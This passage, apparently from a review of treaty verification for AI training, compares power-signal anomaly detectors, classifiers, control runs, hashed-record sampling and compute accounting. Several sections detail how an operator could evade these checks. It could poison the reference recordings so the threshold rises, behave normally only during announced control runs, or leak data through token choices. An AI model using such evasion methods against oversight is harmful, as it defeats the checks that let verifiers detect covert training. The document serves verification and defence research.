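The choice of innocent work is a more basic weakness. Website-fingerprinting researchers have now measured false alarms on real Tor users' traffic. In the AI-training tests, only Jiang and colleagues used a production cluster, and they had no innocent jobs to test on. Rahman and Tajdari tested the widest range of innocent work, but they ran all of it themselves in short sessions. So none of the six tests gives a false-positive rate for the ordinary work of a real data center.

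### How 98.2% changed its meaning

Researchers can misreport even a carefully measured figure when they cite it. In Rahman and Tajdari's paper, 98.2% is the accuracy on the whole collection of runs, where the classifier could train on other runs with the same disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as the average over 20 families of disguise, each left out of the training data in turn. Rahman and Tajdari report 92.2% for that test, which matches the average of the 20 results in their table.

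The mistake is unlikely to be an attempt to oversell, because it makes a rival method look better than it was. The original wording may have contributed. In their discussion of protective hardware, Rahman and Tajdari combine the results of two different tests in one phrase, "98.2% accuracy with leave-one-out adversarial robustness". Kimpson and colleagues cite the same paper correctly, giving both the 98.2% and the range of 43% to 87% for the hardest disguises.

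A treaty verifier who relied on the misquoted figure would expect the classifier to miss about one in 55 cases of training disguised in an unfamiliar way, but in the original test it missed about one in 13.

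## Detectors that check only for departures from declared work

A classifier trained to recognise AI training may miss a disguise that was absent from its training data, and a verifier can't collect examples of disguises that only the operator knows about. The verifier can instead record the workloads that the operator declares and fit a one-class model to those recordings alone. The model then flags anything that doesn't resemble them. Scher and Thiergart proposed a check of this kind, in which inspectors record approved workloads and compare later measurements with them. Hidden training can escape such a check only by looking like one of the declared workloads, which is harder than looking unlike training.

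### When normal activity has no fixed list

Computer-security researchers have long tried to catch intruders by flagging unusual network traffic, but the results in practice have been disappointing. Sommer and Paxson examined why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), and *Mind the Gap* (2020) lists the six difficulties they identified. Machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. Errors have serious consequences. An alarm shows that something is unusual but not what it means. Normal activity varies enormously, detectors are hard to test soundly, and intruders try to avoid detection.

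The variety of normal activity is the hardest of these to overcome through engineering. A spam filter has examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and most new messages resemble one or the other. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic, so it has to treat anything new as suspicious. Something new happens on an office network every day, such as a software update or a late backup, and it is almost never an attack.

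Kimpson points out that a treaty can narrow this open world by requiring the operator to declare every workload. Undeclared work then breaches the agreement even when it is harmless. The verifier needs to know only what declared work looks like, and an alarm means that the traffic doesn't match it. The operator still has a reason to cheat, however, and can now target the recordings of declared work.

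### Kimpson's test on one chip

Kimpson clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used a single language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was processing prompts, generating answers and idling.

To represent violations, Kimpson trained the model openly and under five disguises. In time-sharing, the chip alternates between training and answering queries. In co-location, training runs alongside the declared program and uses the chip's spare capacity. The other three disguises alter the timing of the training steps or lower the chip's power limit.

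The detector divides the current into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers that don't depend on the overall strength of the signal. The one-class model is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the windows at random until each is separated from the rest. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work. The reference consists of the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the threshold.

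With a complete reference, the model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under every disguise, although it had no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on recordings from a separate test day, which contained 192 episodes of time-shared training lasting between five seconds and four minutes. Four were cut short by the end of a recording, and the monitor detected the other 188. Its alarms typically began 3.0 seconds after the first training step. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected only if the monitor had flagged at most a fifth of the windows in the gaps between episodes.

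The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The table breaks the result down and also includes a classifier that Kimpson trained on labelled examples from the same chip.

| Work on the test day | Hours | Alarms, one-class model | Highest alarm rate compatible with that result | Alarms, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 per hour | 3 |
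| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 per hour | 0 |
| Undeclared non-AI programs | 0.95 | 4, covering 99.8% of the time | Not a false alarm | 0 |

Half an hour without a false alarm is very weak evidence that a monitor rarely raises them. A monitor that raised 6.3 false alarms an hour would raise about 150 a day on a single busy chip. The test day included no prompt processing.

It is also unclear how much of the detector's success came from leaving out examples of training. The trained classifier detected all 188 episodes too, though it did worse on one disguise, where it flagged 76% of the windows in its weakest run. Both detectors had recordings of the declared work from the chip they monitored, which may matter more than the choice of detector.

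The margin was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score from the co-located run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. Kimpson estimated that a different sample of the recordings used to set the threshold could have raised it to as much as 0.641.

### Published classifiers on the same recordings

Detectors without recordings from the monitored chip did much worse. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had published with their 97% result. One used only the recordings of undisguised work, and the other also used those of disguised training. The table gives the share of Kimpson's windows that each classifier labelled as training.

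| Work on Kimpson's chip | Classifier without disguises | Classifier with disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Open training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating answers | 0% | 0% |
| Processing prompts | 2.4% | 100% |
| Co-location, one quarter training | 100% | 100% |
| Co-location, half training | 0% | 100% |
| Co-location, three quarters training | 100% | 100% |

The classifier trained on the disguises caught every window of hidden training but also flagged every window of declared prompt processing. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have told from either classifier which result to expect. Some of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises mixed training steps with ordinary serving, so the classifier may have learned to treat slightly unfamiliar serving as disguised training.

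An average would have hidden the problem because Kimpson had five times as many windows of answer generation as of prompt processing. Overall, the classifier flagged only 16.7% of declared work, which was below the 20% allowed by Kimpson's preliminary check.

The rebuilt classifiers reached about 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%, so they were not exact copies. The two teams' equipment also filtered the signal differently. A treaty verifier who moved a classifier from a test cluster to an operator's site would face similar differences.

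### Loud and silent failures

The accuracy of a one-class model depends on its reference recordings. In one check, Kimpson fitted a model to ten windows from about four minutes of answer generation. It flagged 11% of the windows in the rest of that run and 29% of windows from the same work on other days. With the full reference, which included answer generation from several days, only 0.6% of such windows were flagged on the test day. The short reference also used a different flagging rule, so the results from the two references are not directly comparable, but a verifier who made all the recordings in one visit could expect many false alarms.

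Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which produce alarms on declared work, from silent ones, in which the monitor misses training and nothing seems wrong. Leaving a workload out of the reference altogether is a loud failure, like the near-constant alarm on idle time described earlier. The silent failures are more dangerous:

| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
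| Prompt processing left out of the model's data | Not measured | All prompt processing flagged |
| Model fitted only to answer generation, but threshold also set on idle time | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| 18 windows of training added to the 340 that set the threshold | Co-located run with half training missed completely | Fewer flags than before |
| 50 windows of training added to the 680 that fit the model | Full fine-tuning missed completely | No sign of a fault |

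The result in the second row can occur without any cheating. The model was trained only on answer generation, so it gave idle time high anomaly scores. When Kimpson included idle time in the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose to 0.786, above the scores of all the co-located training.

An operator could produce the same effect on purpose. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed. Once training makes up 5% of those windows, the training windows take the highest scores and the threshold rises to their level. In a recording of about half an hour, that requires eighteen windows, or 90 seconds of training.

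If the data used to fit the detector include training, the detector treats it as declared work. Fifty windows of training, or about four minutes, were enough to hide full fine-tuning, in which every parameter changes. Even then, the detector flagged every use of a lighter method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model.

The verifier therefore has to be sure that the operator isn't training while the reference is recorded. Kimpson compares this with nuclear warhead inspections that match each warhead against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. Scher and Thiergart warn that even inspectors with access to the code may find it difficult to know whether it is the code that is running.

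### Control runs

A monitor that flags nothing may be working correctly or may have failed. The verifier can check by carrying out a control run, a piece of training that both sides know about, and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of open training, while the one that idle time had made ineffective flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have revealed the failure.

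Testing a monitor on open training does not reveal some faults. After Kimpson added the 18 windows of training to the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the co-located run but still flagged more than 99.6% of open training. A verifier who tested the monitor only on open training would have concluded that it worked. Control runs therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training they represent does.

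The one-class model needs no examples of disguised training, but the verifier still needs them to check the model, and can't be sure of having thought of the best disguise. Kimpson's test has the same gap. None of its disguises adapted to the detector, and they did not include the diluted form of light fine-tuning that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

The operator also controls the chip used for control runs. It could let the monitor work normally during announced control runs and interfere at other times, for instance by running unusual permitted work whenever the verifier updates the threshold. Unannounced control runs would help, but the verifier would need a way to start them without the operator's staff knowing which job was the control.

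### A model fitted to training

A one-class model can also work in the opposite direction, by confirming that a run declared as training really is training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, fitted one for this purpose to power readings from the training of Llama language models on a single chip.

Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama reference. Serving was much further away, and so was training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Training BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary.

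This result is useful for confirming a declaration, because the pattern carried over to a model family that was not in the detector's reference data. Using the detector to search for covert training would be risky. The ResNet-50 runs were also training, but the detector classified them as unlike the reference, so an operator could escape detection by training in a way that departs from it. If the reference consisted of permitted work instead, the same departure would trigger an alarm.

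### Hashing the traffic and checking random samples

Cankaya and colleagues propose checking declarations by rerunning a sample of the work rather than by inferring anything from the shape of a signal. Their boundary device sends hashes to the verifier, which picks some at random, and the operator has to supply the prompts and answers behind them. A secure facility then runs the declared model on the same prompts and checks that the result produces the same hash.

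The operator commits itself to the data before it knows which hashes the verifier will pick. Suppose that a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the probability that every checked record is honest is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The verifier therefore has a 96% chance of catching the operator. The total number of records doesn't matter, so 3,200 checks would work equally well for a cluster ten times as large if the share of false records stayed the same. If only 0.01% were false, the same 3,200 checks would find one just 27% of the time, and the verifier would need about 32,000 checks for a 96% chance.

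The formula holds only if the operator can't predict or influence the choice of records and every false record fails its check. If a false record passed half the time, the probability of detection would fall from 96% to 80%. Honest records must also pass, but AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding depends on the order of operations. If that caused one honest record in 10,000 to fail, a verifier who made 3,200 checks on an honest operator would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. If the chips repeated calculations exactly, there would be no false alarms, and the rarity of violations would no longer reduce precision.

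Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work in which models ran with exactly repeatable results, but nobody has yet built the device they propose. They estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would need to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of records a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

The 96% figure refers to false records, not covert training. A training run that stays inside the building creates no records at the boundary until the operator tries to move the finished model out. Cankaya and colleagues say their device targets this last step and doesn't directly prevent covert work. The device also has to be the only way for data to leave the building.

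Even then, an operator could hide data in the answers by steering the language model's partly random choice of each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through if the checks tolerate small differences. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Checks that reproduced the answers exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

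### What an alarm means

An alarm from a one-class model means that the chip did something unlike the declared work, not that anyone trained a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost the whole time undeclared non-AI programs were running. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out all the steps of training but discarded each update. A higher score isn't stronger evidence of training, because hidden training, open training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

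Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. An anomaly there starts an inquiry but is not a finding of guilt. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report for a programme that supports the agency, anomalies normally have innocent causes, and the inquiry is meant to determine how significant they are.

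The verifier of an AI treaty would need two precision figures, one for detecting any undeclared work and one for detecting covert training. Suppose each of 200 sites makes one harmless, undeclared change a month, and the monitor notices every one. It would raise 2,400 alarms a year, all correct, because undeclared work did take place. If there were also one covert training run, only 1 alarm in 2,401 would lead to it. The number of alarms per site each year would depend as much on how carefully operators kept their declarations up to date as on the detector's errors.

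Most inquiries could be short. The operator would say what the chip had been doing, and inspectors could ask the operator to repeat the work while they watched. If the new recording matched the one that caused the alarm, the explanation would probably be right. If the work was permitted, the verifier could add it to the reference. But each addition would give the operator another chance to slip training into the recordings, and would widen the range of signals the monitor accepts.

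### Can the operator list everything?

Kimpson's chip had three kinds of declared work, and the reference had to include all of them. One model could cover all three, so the verifier would not need a separate detector for each. An operator that served many models to a changing number of users would have far more to declare, and Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow in that case.

Suppose an operator serves 30 models, and the verifier records each model doing two kinds of work, with 15 minutes per kind on each of three days. That makes 45 hours of supervised recording for each type of chip, which must be repeated after any software change that alters the signal. A company could manage this on a cluster that only serves users. On a research cluster, engineers write new experiments every day, so the list of recorded work would be out of date before the inspectors finished. The agreement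 could require operators to keep the two kinds of cluster separate, but a covert run would be easiest to explain away on a research cluster.

The list may not have to be complete. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator shows that the work not yet verified is too small for a violation. If a cluster has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 95% of its time is verified, the remaining 5% could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, below a limit of 10²⁵. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same 5% could perform about six times the limit.

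The accounts must also match what the chips actually did. To save memory, chips often repeat some operations during training, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated operations and use the time for something else.

A power meter alone can't show whether a chip did only its declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a given energy reading could include. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In an invented example, a trillion declared operations could honestly use anything from 1.0 to 1.4 joules, so the verifier has to allow for 1.4. An operator that used only 1.0 would have 0.4 joules left for hidden work. If the hidden operations used 0.5 joules per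 trillion, it could run 0.8 trillion of them for every declared trillion.

Based on measurements from A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted the strictest of the other restrictions. Detailed declarations that the verifier can check therefore limit hidden work far more than the meter alone does, although 5.9% of a very large cluster could still be enough for a violation.

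### From supply current to network traffic

Kimpson measured only the current of one chip and found no earlier study that tested such a check on any signal measured outside the chip. Nobody seems to have tried it on traffic inside an AI data center. Scher and Thiergart include network activity among the signals that inspectors could record, and there are reasons to expect the check to have some success. Copies of a model that only answer text prompts exchange very little data with each other, so an ordinary training run between them would stand out, whatever the timing of its traffic. The verifier could also collect months of declared traffic from the same links it monitors, which avoids the drop in accuracy that occurs when website-fingerprinting classifiers are used on a new network.

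The first obstacle, for electrical current as well as network traffic, is that a meter or network tap covering a whole rack or building records many jobs at once. Kimpson and colleagues expect meters fitted to existing data centers to operate at that level and take around ten readings a second. If 20 declared jobs share a link and each can be on or off, there are about a million combinations, and the reference could contain only a small part of them. A new combination might trigger an alarm even though every job in it was declared.

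Users can also change the load on a service within minutes, for example when news breaks or a customer submits very long documents, without any change in what the operator has declared. To avoid constant false alarms, the verifier would have to accept a wide range of traffic volumes and timing patterns, and an operator could fit low-communication training into that range.

A network tap would miss some of the hidden training that Kimpson detected. A hidden program that shares a single chip with declared work changes the chip's electrical current but need not send anything to another server. A training run large enough to break a treaty would eventually have to combine results from many servers, but it could do so rarely, and at times when declared work was also moving a lot of data.

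A traffic monitor would probably have the same silent failures too. Loading a model onto a server produces a burst of traffic far above the normal level of serving. If such bursts filled more than 5% of the windows used to set the threshold but were missing from the data used to fit the detector, they would raise the threshold, just as idle time did on Kimpson's chip. The monitor could then miss training that sent less data than loading a model does.
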